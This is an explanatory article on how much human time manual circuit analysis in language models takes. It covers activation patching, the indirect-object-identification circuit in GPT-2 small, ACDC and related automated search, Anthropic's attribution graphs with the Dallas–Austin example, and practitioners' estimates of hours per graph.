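# How much human time manual circuit analysis and attribution graph interpretation take

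## What a person does when analysing a circuit by hand

Circuit analysis is a way of explaining how a language model produces a particular behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. A researcher picks something the model does, such as ending a sentence with the right city, finds the internal parts responsible for it, and works out what each part contributes. Those parts and the connections between them are the circuit.

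Computers run the model and do the arithmetic, but people have done most of the explaining, and their time limits how many behaviours the field can study. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) called the reliance on manual inspection a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviours.

What a researcher spends time on depends on the workflow. In the patching workflow, which was used to find most of the early circuits in language models, the researcher tests the model's large components one at a time and discards those that make no difference. In the attribution-graph workflow, which Anthropic published in 2025, software draws a graph of much smaller units for a single prompt, and the researcher reads and simplifies it.

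### Inside the model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token by passing the text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons that processes the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. An early head can therefore influence a much later one both directly and through the heads and MLPs in between. At the end, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

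Heads and MLPs are awkward units of explanation because each does many unrelated jobs. Single neurons have the same problem, since a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. Each feature is active on few inputs and often represents a recognisable concept. A transcoder is a network of features trained to replace the model's MLP layers, and in a cross-layer transcoder one feature can write to several later layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

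This section uses their introductory example throughout. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The output alone doesn't show whether the model got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

### The patching workflow

Conmy and colleagues drew their description of this workflow from several earlier projects. The workflow has three steps, which researchers repeat as needed, followed by interpretation.

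**Choosing a behaviour, a dataset and a metric.** The researcher notices something the model does, writes a set of prompts that bring it out, and picks a metric for how well the model does it. Conmy and colleagues illustrate this with a 2023 study of GPT-2 Small by Hanna, Liu and Variengien. GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with "18", "19" or a larger two-digit number, and never with "17" or less. The researchers' metric was the probability of the numbers above 17 minus the probability of the rest. They also wrote a corrupted dataset of similar sentences that give the model no reason to favour particular endings, which supplies the replacement values for later patching.

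All of this depends on human judgement, and mistakes made here affect the later steps. A vaguely defined behaviour yields a mixture of several circuits, which is harder to interpret than one. Conmy and colleagues found that the search methods they tested were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts. For the Dallas prompt, a researcher might write a few dozen prompts about different cities, pair each with a prompt about a city in another state (Oakland for Dallas, say), and measure the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento".

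**Choosing the units.** Next the researcher decides how finely to divide the model. A coarse graph has whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes. A finer one might have separate nodes for individual neurons, for each position in the text, or for the three inputs of an attention head (the query and key, which determine which positions the head attends to, and the value, which determines what it copies from them). Software can build any of these graphs, but the researcher has to choose the level of detail the explanation needs. A finer graph has more connections to test.

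Activation patching means replacing an internal value with its value from another input, to see whether the output depends on it. In the Dallas case, the researcher would run the model on the Dallas prompt, overwrite one connection with its value from the Oakland prompt, and check how far the lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento" shrinks. If the lead barely changes, the researcher discards the connection. The researcher usually starts at the output node, keeps the important connections into it, and then repeats the process for the nodes those connections come from, working back towards the input.

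Each test is a run of the model, which takes almost none of the person's time. The person spends more time deciding what to patch next, how large a change counts as important, and what values to substitute. Some projects have replaced values with zeros and others with an average over the dataset. Critics argue that both practices push the model into states it would never reach by itself, and Conmy and colleagues prefer values from another real input. They describe the patching step as time-consuming, and their algorithm, ACDC, automates it.

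Researchers repeat the three steps with a slightly different dataset or a different level of detail until, as Conmy and colleagues put it, "they are satisfied with the explanation of the circuit components". The procedure has no fixed stopping point, so two careful teams could spend very different numbers of hours and find much the same circuit.

**Interpreting what remains.** Patching identifies a small graph of components that matter but doesn't explain why they matter. The researcher forms a hypothesis about each node and tests it. In the study of years, Hanna, Liu and Variengien concluded that certain early components respond to the "17" and that later ones raise the logits of larger numbers. For the Dallas prompt, the circuit left after patching would be a list of heads and MLP layers, none of them labelled "Texas". If some of them did represent Texas, the researcher would have to suspect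 it first and then write new prompts to check.

### The attribution-graph workflow

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features led to an output and how strongly they influenced each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and its companion paper (Lindsey and colleagues) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Compared with patching, the method shifts the human work to reading the graph after it has been generated. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes the open-source software for the method, notes that a user needs only a single prompt, whereas earlier tools for feature circuits required a dataset and a metric.

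#### Generating and pruning the graph

Software does almost all of this stage, provided that someone has already trained a transcoder for the model. The software replaces the model's MLP layers with the transcoder and runs the prompt through the resulting replacement model. For the 18-layer research model in *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement model with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of test prompts. To make up the difference on the prompt being studied, the software adds error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce and can't be interpreted. It also fixes the model's attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt.

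The nodes of the resulting graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. An edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*(*s*) is how active *s* is on this prompt and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the strength of the connection between the two. With the attention patterns fixed, these effects simply add up, so the edges into a feature sum to the total input that makes it fire. The price of this tidiness is that the graph shows what information moved from one position to another and leaves out why the model moved it. A research group called OpenMOSS has since extended the method with nodes for attention, and Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs, offers a version of the Dallas graph that includes them.

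Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. At the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, it typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, while the share of the behaviour explained falls by only 20%. So far the person has chosen the prompt, the output token to explain, and how much influence the pruned graph should keep. On Neuronpedia, a user types in a prompt and gets the graph almost immediately.

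After choosing a prompt, a researcher generally has to read some way into its graph before finding out whether it will provide insight. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

#### Reading features and giving them labels

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) describes the usual practice as starting at the output with the final logit, picking out the nodes that influence it most, and looking at the texts on which each of them is most active. Clicking on a node in the interface shows its strongest inputs and the nodes it influences most. If the node is a feature, the interface also shows passages of text on which the feature fires and the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers. The analyst uses this information to infer what the feature represents, types in a label, and moves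 on to the nodes that feed into it.

Some features are easy to label. Those in the early layers often respond to one word or a few related words, and those in the late layers often promote one particular token. Ameisen and colleagues found that features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work to label, because the reader has to weigh the text examples, the promoted tokens and the neighbouring nodes against each other. They sometimes started from automatically generated labels, but generally found human labels more reliable.

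The Dallas graph has examples of both sorts. Four of its features fire most strongly on the exact word "capital", and a reader can recognise this at a glance. Another fires on the word "capitals", later in questions about state capitals, and on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. A sixth responds to phrases for "capital" in several languages, including Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. The reader has to notice what these texts have in common, and it helps to know or look up what the foreign phrases mean.

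Another feature is active on various landmarks in central Texas. The token it promotes most is "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues judged this to be its most relevant aspect on the Dallas prompt. A reader who saw only the text examples would probably call it a Texas feature. Lindsey and colleagues say that calling something an output feature, one that matters for what it makes the model say, requires a "holistic evaluation" of its outputs, its contexts and its place in the graph. The list of promoted tokens is not enough by itself, because it is often uninformative for early-layer features, which act mostly through other features.

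#### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph still has far too many nodes to take in, so the reader merges those that play a similar role. Such a group, under one name, is a supernode. Lindsey and colleagues formed the main ones in the Dallas graph as follows:

- "capital" holds the features for the word and those for the general concept, in whatever language. They differ slightly in meaning, but on this prompt they all seem to represent the idea of a capital.
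- "Texas" holds several features for different contexts connected with the state, leaving out any that are specific to Dallas or Austin.
- "say a capital" mixes two kinds of evidence. One member promotes the names of U.S. state capitals. Another promotes national capitals more strongly but is most active on lists of U.S. states with their capitals. A third promotes an apparently unrelated set of tokens and qualifies because it often fires just before the name of a national capital.
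- "say Austin" holds features that push the model towards that one token, such as the feature for central Texas landmarks.

The features that respond to the city itself form a "Dallas" group.

Whether features are similar enough to group into a supernode depends on the prompt and on the claim the researcher wants to make. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model has to complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. On a prompt about the history of watches, the same merger might lose something important. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They accept a feature with several unrelated meanings if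 one of them is relevant to the prompt.

They tried to automate this step by clustering features according to what they write into the model or how they connect in the graph, but no automated method covered the range of groupings they needed. Later in 2025, Hanna and colleagues still called labeling and creating supernodes "highly manual processes", although newer work such as *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) uses a language model for both tasks.

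Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and published a graph with 19 feature nodes in five supernodes, including six nodes under "Texas" and five under "capital". A reader can check a diagram of that size in a few minutes, but it doesn't show how many other features somebody examined and left out.

#### Tracing the paths

Once the supernodes are in place, the software can add up the connections between them, and the person looks for routes from the prompt to the answer. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which promotes "say Austin". Along another route, "capital" promotes "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps here, and that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside. They then drew a simplified diagram, which they stress leaves out much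 of what the model does. The researcher again decides how much to leave out.

#### Testing the explanation with interventions

So far the explanation describes the replacement model, and the original model may work differently. The researcher therefore runs intervention experiments, suppressing or amplifying features in the original model to test whether the explanation predicts the effects. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any effects, so that they could not adjust the groups to suit the results.

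They suppressed each supernode in turn by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "capital", "say a capital" weakened and "Texas" stayed about the same. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. These results fit the two-step account.

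A stronger test replaces the intermediate step. If the model uses "Texas" to reach its answer, substituting another state should change the answer to that state's capital. To find features for California, the researchers generated a new graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is" and repeated the reading and grouping. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

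Hanna and colleagues got the same result on Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10, within layers 16 to 21. This changed the most likely answer from "Austin", with a probability of 0.44, to "Sacramento", with 0.30, and "Austin" fell to 0.09. Neuronpedia lets users run such tests from the graph itself. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, used it to suppress the "Texas" step and got Albany, the capital of New York. Suppressing "capital" gave "Texas". Lin calls this pretty strong evidence, but not proof.

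A computer carries out an intervention in one run of the model, but a person decides which supernodes to test, at what strength and over which layers, and whether the result supports the explanation. Judging the result takes some technical knowledge, because with the kind of intervention Lindsey and colleagues used, some effects on features in earlier layers match the graph automatically and so don't confirm it. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

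### Five things that "effort" can mean

Accurate answers to how long it takes to analyse a circuit by hand can differ by orders of magnitude, because "time" can refer to several quantities. Researcher-hours are the total hours of hands-on work by everyone involved. Calendar time is the time from the start of a project to its end, regardless of how much of it anyone spent working.

| Kind of effort | What it counts | What it leaves open |
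|---|---|---|
| Researcher-hours per graph | Hands-on work on one prompt, from opening the graph to a labelled diagram, with or without interventions | Prompts that led nowhere; learning; tool-building |
| Researcher-hours per project | All hands-on work by everyone on the project | How much of it went into any one circuit or graph |
| Calendar time | Weeks or months from start to end | How many people worked, and for what share of their time |
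| Time to learn the tools | Practice before a person can read graphs competently | How fast that person works afterwards |
| Time to build the tools | Training transcoders, writing the software and the interface | How many analyses will share the cost |

In a hypothetical project, two researchers each work 20 hours a week for ten weeks and publish five graphs. The project took 400 researcher-hours, or 80 hours per published graph. Reading, labeling and grouping may have taken only an afternoon per graph, with the rest of the time spent on abandoned prompts, debugging, discussion and writing. "Ten weeks", "80 hours" and "an afternoon" would all be accurate, but comparing one team's afternoon with another's ten weeks would suggest an enormous difference in speed where there might be none.

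Figures per graph are also hard to interpret because some graphs yield no insight. If one prompt in four yields an insight and the failures take as long as the successes, each insight takes four graphs' worth of hours. Failures may well be quicker, since a researcher can give up early, but a figure that counts only successful graphs will still be too low by an unknown amount. A per-graph figure would also understate the time behind the Dallas finding, which required analysing two graphs because the swap needed a complete second one, for Oakland.

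The time required also depends on experience. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the interface "is fairly complex and takes some time to become proficient at using". Birardi cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced circuit tracer. He spent several days on the Dallas graph by hand while still working out his own method. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they describe different people doing different work.

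The time spent building tools can add a lot or almost nothing to each analysis, depending on how many analyses use them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that training a cross-layer transcoder takes significant effort up front, but say this is made up for later when finding circuits. According to Anthropic, two of its research fellows developed the open-source library, with two staff researchers as mentors, and Lin reports that four teams split the work of developing and comparing eleven types of transcoder. Neuronpedia's users then generated almost 5,000 graphs with the published tools. The building time should be divided by the number of graphs that somebody actually analysed, which is surely smaller, because a user can generate a graph in moments and never read it. Dividing even years of engineering by 5,000 would give very little time per graph and understate the time per analysis.

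The hours spent on the two workflows are also hard to compare because the results differ in scope. A circuit from patching describes a behaviour across a whole dataset of prompts, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt. Hanna and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs for many prompts into a single account of how the model does the task, so multiplying the hours per graph by the number of prompts would not give the time needed for an equivalent circuit.

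## Project records for circuits found by activation patching

One of the best-documented circuits from the patching workflow comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how the language model GPT-2 small identifies who is receiving something in a sentence. All five authors worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt yet to explain end to end something a language model does naturally. Their account shows what the human work consisted of, but they recorded almost nothing about how long it took.

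### The task and the method

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues called the task of completing such sentences indirect object identification (IOI). They chose it because it is linguistically meaningful and a short rule solves it: list the names, cross out any that appears twice, and answer with the one that remains.

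"Interpretability in the Wild" uses test sentences generated from 15 templates, 100 first names and a handmade list of places and objects. On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The main metric, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one, averaged 3.56. The corrupted dataset uses the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice and no name is the clear answer.

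Activation patching can show that an attention head matters, but not whether it acts directly or through later heads, because the changed output also flows through them. Wang and colleagues developed a variant, path patching, to isolate the direct effect. They run the model on a normal sentence and replace one head's output with its value from the three-name sentence. They hold the other heads at their normal values so that the change reaches only a chosen destination. The drop in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences, measures how much that direct connection matters.

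Software can scan all 144 heads of GPT-2 small this way. The researchers then looked at which words the important heads attend to, guessed what each head does, and designed experiments to check each guess. They worked backwards from the output, which they found easiest.

### Finding the heads

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The table follows the order of the published account, and its numbers give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.

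| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend from the last word to the second "John" and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
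| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, and signal the repetition by this other route |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the Name Movers are missing |

The first scan, with the output as the destination, identified three heads that raise the logit difference and two that lower it. The first three attend strongly to the correct name, so the researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. In the same test, the other two heads did the opposite and suppressed the name.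 Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads, which they call Negative Name Movers, help the model hedge so that its loss is lower when it is wrong.

The researchers next asked why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They ran a scan with the Name Movers' queries as the destination and found the four S-Inhibition heads. When they patched all four together, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

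These heads could be passing on either of two things: which name to avoid, or which position in the sentence to avoid. To separate the two, the researchers wrote new sets of sentences in which they changed the names, swapped the positions, or did both. They patched the S-Inhibition heads with values from each set and found that a simple sum fitted the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × *P* + 0.99 × *T*

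Here *P* is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and *T* is 1, 0 or −1 if the name information is intact, random or reversed. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. A computer did the patching, but a person had to think of the distinction between position and name and write sentences that would reveal it.

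The S-Inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Another scan found four candidates, which the researchers sorted by eye into Duplicate Token and Induction heads. They checked both groups on sequences of random tokens. They then scanned for heads that the Induction heads depend on and found the two Previous Token heads. The circuit also includes three heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) with less distinct attention patterns, which the paper calls "fuzzy" members of their classes.

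The researchers found the last class of heads unexpectedly, when they removed all three Name Movers at once to check that they had missed no copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over their function. The researchers kept eight of these as Backup Name Movers, using a 2% cutoff that they describe as arbitrary. The reported circuit also grew during revision, from 26 heads in the 2022 version of *Interpretability in the Wild* to 28 in the abstract for ICLR 2023.

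### Testing the explanation

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the circuit. To test one of them, faithfulness, they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values from the three-name sentences and measured how well the circuit did the task. It kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Faithfulness alone can be misleading if the model has two ways of doing the same thing and the researcher has found only one. The second criterion, completeness, compares the circuit with the full model after the same heads are removed from both. If the circuit includes everything relevant, performance should drop equally in both. This held when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but a search designed to find the worst case turned up sets for which the gap between the circuit and the model was as large as 87% of the original logit difference. These sets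 mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

The third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to contribute something. For each head, the researchers found a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing the head itself then changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also reports tests of a smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers or the fuzzy heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. But removing random sets of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. A team that tested only for faithfulness could have stopped at the smaller circuit and spent less time.

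Finally, the researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the passage, so both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so extra text alone doesn't explain the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough effort, someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

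### What stayed unexplained

The researchers could not explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They found only weak evidence that the model encodes the position to avoid using the distance between the two occurrences of the name. They barely studied the MLPs, although the model can't do the task if all MLPs after the first layer are removed. They also didn't know why the backup heads exist, but suggested that the model learned to compensate because parts of the network were randomly deactivated during training.

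The companion post *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification* adds that the logit difference varied between sentences with a standard deviation of about 40%, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. They think the model probably uses slightly different circuits for different templates, and that they found the one most active on average.

One of them later tested the explanation by causal scrubbing, a stricter method that randomises whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant. The model kept an average of 50% of its logit difference with the MLPs left as black boxes, as in the paper, and 22% under a more specific version of the hypothesis. The spread across sentences was larger than either average.

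In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran the model on all 9 million sentences that fit half of the original templates and found that it gets a noticeable share of the names wrong, including "Lisa". An average over random sentences had hidden this. Nanda discussed the paper with three of its authors in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, and the accompanying list of open problems included the role of the MLPs, how position is encoded and when backup heads take over. He still considered the circuit perhaps the third well-understood one in a real model. A figure for the project's hours would therefore measure the time taken to reach this incomplete level of understanding.

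### What the IOI analysis cost

In the 2022 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues don't report how many hours or months the work took, or who did what. They mention time only once, to explain that they left out a closer study of the weights of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads "due to time constraints". A full validation would therefore have taken longer than the project did.

The companion post gives only one duration for the research. One author spent an hour thinking about adversarial examples before finding the sentences that confuse the model. That figure is exact, but it covers only a small task at the end, when the circuit was already known. Another figure on the same page, about an hour and a half, is the time somebody spent reviewing the work afterwards and is not a record of project time.

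The post gives more detail about where the time went. The authors call picking the task "a large part of this work". They also describe a mistake in their early experiments, where they removed a head by replacing its output with an average over other IOI sentences from the same template. Those sentences all contain a repeated name, so the average preserved the information that a name was repeated. Removing the Duplicate Token and Induction heads therefore seemed to do little harm, which initially misled the researchers about two classes of heads that later proved important. They fixed this by averaging over the three-name sentences instead. The final circuit diagram doesn't show this mistake, but the hours spent on it are part of the time the discovery took, as are the hours the team spent adding functions to EasyTransformer, the open-source library by Nanda that they used.

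Neither Nanda's introduction to the walkthrough nor Conmy's *Automatic patching for discovering circuits* gives a duration, although Conmy had just finished working on the IOI paper. None of these accounts gives a start date or the share of their time the five authors spent on the work, so researcher-hours can't be calculated from the number of authors and the publication date.

### Other circuits from the same period

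The Greater-Than study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien, which looked at how a model compares years, also used GPT-2 small. The late components that raise the probability of larger numbers are MLPs, and the earlier components include attention heads.

Heimersheim and Janiak studied a smaller language model that completes the documentation of a Python function. The function's first line lists its arguments in order, for example "state", "size" and "shape". After descriptions of "state" and "size", the model has to predict "shape". As with IOI, the right answer follows from a simple rule, and many examples are easy to generate.

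Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied how a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Earlier, Cammarata and colleagues had explained a family of neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1, sometimes testing parts of the network by setting their values to zero.

The project with the most complete explanation concerned a far simpler model. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They found that the model turns each number into an angle and adds the numbers by combining rotations. For an angle proportional to *a* and another proportional to *b*, it uses identities such as

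cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

where *w* is a frequency chosen so that 113 steps make a whole number of turns. Since a full turn leads back to the starting point, the remainder comes out automatically. This explanation covers everything the model does, whereas the IOI circuit covers one behaviour among a great many.

It is also the only one of these projects with a clue to its calendar time. When Nanda published the first results in 2022, he wrote in *Interlude* that he had left his job at Anthropic "a few months ago" and had since been taking time off and doing some independent research. If the project began after he left, the first version took at most a few months, including an unknown amount of time off. The later paper had five authors and contained further work, so those few months don't cover the whole project.

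| Work | Model | What the researchers found | People | Stated time | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Wang and colleagues (2022) | GPT-2 small | 26 attention heads in seven classes | 5 authors | One hour, for the adversarial examples only | The authors, in their companion post |
| Greater-Than, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) | GPT-2 small | Late MLPs that favour later years, and the components that supply the starting year | 3 authors | | |
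| Docstring, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) | A small language model | A circuit that predicts the next argument name | 2 authors | | |
| Multiple choice, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Components involved in choosing the answer letter | | | |
| Modular addition, Nanda and colleagues (2023) | A small transformer | Addition by rotation, explained in full | 5 authors | No project duration; first results came "a few months" after Nanda left his job | Nanda |
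| Curve detectors, Cammarata and colleagues | InceptionV1 | Neurons that detect curves | | | |

Where "stated time" is blank, the researchers may still have published a figure somewhere. Author counts are a poor guide to effort, because an author may have run most of the experiments or only given occasional advice.

### Automating the search with ACDC

Conmy began automating the search soon after finishing the IOI paper. His prototype started at the output, replaced each incoming connection with its value from the corrupted dataset, and kept the connections whose replacement changed the logit difference by more than a threshold. With the threshold at 7%, it found the Name Movers, but only one of the four S-Inhibition heads and part of the induction mechanism.

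He described two weaknesses in the program. First, it missed heads whose individual effects fell below its threshold. For example, if five heads each add 1 to the output and the threshold is 2, the program finds none of them, although together they produce the whole effect. Second, it couldn't turn its graph into an explanation, because it had no way of recognising that several heads do the same job and belong in one group, as the three Name Movers do.

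The published algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), begins with the whole model and removes connections. Conmy and colleagues measure the damage by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. If *G* is the full model, *H* is what remains of it so far, and *H′* is *H* without the connection being tested, ACDC deletes the connection for good when

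*D*(*G*‖*H′*) − *D*(*G*‖*H*) < *τ*

where *D* is the average KL divergence between their predictions and *τ* is a threshold that the researcher sets. Suppose that *τ* is 0.01 and the divergence is currently 0.050. If it rises to 0.053 without a certain connection, the connection goes. If it rises to 0.080, the connection stays. The algorithm tests all the connections into one node, then moves on to the next node further back, until it reaches the input. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

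On the Greater-Than task, ACDC recovered all five types of component in the manual circuit. It kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. This is good evidence that ACDC can avoid including irrelevant connections, but it doesn't show that ACDC found every connection in the manual circuit.

The result also came from a task with a known answer. Conmy and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and compared the output with circuits that people had already worked out. A researcher studying a new behaviour has no such circuit and must judge from other evidence whether the threshold is right. If people overlooked an important connection in the manual circuit, the comparison also counts it as an error when ACDC finds that connection.

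ACDC's performance varied with its settings. Conmy and colleagues compared it with two older methods they had adapted, and ACDC did best on IOI, Greater-Than and one of two tiny artificial models with known algorithms. On both artificial models, it did poorly when the replacement values came from corrupted inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold when those values were zeros. It worked well on the Docstring task with a task-specific metric, but on IOI the logit difference gave worse results than KL divergence. In one case, the order in which it tested the connections changed the outcome. The researchers concluded that the method "is not robust". Someone who uses it on a new behaviour may therefore need to try several settings and compare the resulting circuits, which reduces the time saved.

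ACDC automated only the search. People still had to choose the behaviour, write both datasets, select the metric and the level of detail, and interpret the parts that remained. In the IOI project, interpretation included the experiments on name and position, the copying test for the Name Movers and the checks on random tokens, none of which ACDC would have replaced. The show notes for Conmy's interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution describe ACDC as automating the most time-consuming aspects of the research. This may well be right, but the notes give no breakdown of hours, so it is impossible to say how much of a project's human time ACDC saves.

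#### Faster searches

ACDC has to run the model again for each connection it tests, which means tens of thousands of runs even for GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching, a later method, replaces these runs with an estimate. As Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery* explains, the method approximates the effect of corrupting a connection by

effect ≈ (*e*corrupted − *e*clean) · ∂*L*/∂*e*

where *e*clean and *e*corrupted are the values that the connection carries on the two inputs, and ∂*L*/∂*e* is the gradient, which shows how sensitive the metric *L* is to small changes in that value. Because one backward pass through the model yields the gradients for all connections, the program can score them all at once. It then sorts them and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The estimate assumes that the metric changes in proportion to the value, so it can be wrong where a large change has a different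 effect from a small one. Even so, the method outperformed ACDC at recovering the known IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than circuits.

The gain over ACDC is mostly in computing time. With either program, the researcher sets up the task, starts the search and gets a graph of unlabeled components. A faster search helps a researcher compare many settings, but interpreting each graph takes as much work as before. Later work on automated grouping and labeling addresses the interpretation.

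### What these records can establish

The records of this period rarely include even a rough total, such as three months of full-time work, for how long a first discovery took with false leads and faulty experiments included. The closest is Nanda's remark about modular addition, which suggests that the first results took months rather than years of calendar time. The published accounts of IOI describe a substantial project but don't give enough detail to estimate how many weeks or months it took.

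The time a first discovery takes also depends on how long the researcher spends finding out what to look for. In The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda said his most productive mode of research had been plotting things or following his curiosity when he was confused about a system. Hours spent this way are hard to assign to a particular circuit, and two equally able researchers could need very different amounts of time.

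Someone who repeats the analysis avoids most of this. A researcher reproducing IOI can start with the list of heads, the right corrupted dataset and a notebook in which Wang and colleagues rerun some of their key experiments. Even a researcher studying a new behaviour now has path patching, standard libraries and automated search from the start. So even if we knew how many hours the original analysis took in 2022, that figure would overstate the manual effort a comparable analysis takes today, and nobody could work out by how much from the original record.

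The same hours might underestimate the time needed for other behaviours. Wang and colleagues call their approach "streetlight interpretability" because they looked where they expected to see something. They wanted a crisp task with a definite algorithm, and they warn that IOI is probably unrepresentative of how hard interpretability is in general. Nanda makes a similar point about modular addition in his self-review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, calling interpretation "unusually easy" for a small model on a clean algorithmic task. A behaviour that depends on many weak, overlapping influences could take much longer to analyse. Researchers might also fail to explain it, and then there might be no published circuit to match with the hours they spent.

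## Practitioners' estimates for attribution graphs

Several people have published estimates of how many hours attribution graphs take, unlike for most of the patching projects. Most of these estimates are a single clause in an announcement or a paper's introduction, and researchers who automate the work cite them to show why automation is worthwhile.

### The figures and their wording

Anthropic published the earliest estimate in March 2025, when it announced the method. It wrote that understanding the circuits takes "a few hours of human effort", even on prompts of only tens of words. It listed this as a limitation, along with the fact that a graph captures only a fraction of the model's computation. It added that explaining the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning would require a better method and perhaps AI help with interpreting the results.

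Later that year Birardi wrote that analysing a single prompt takes "~2 hours for an experienced circuit tracer", citing a Neuronpedia video. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), written with Gonçalo Paulo of the research group EleutherAI, puts manual reading at "on the order of two hours per prompt", again for an experienced circuit tracer. The newer wording is less precise, since "on the order of" could cover anything from under an hour to half a day.

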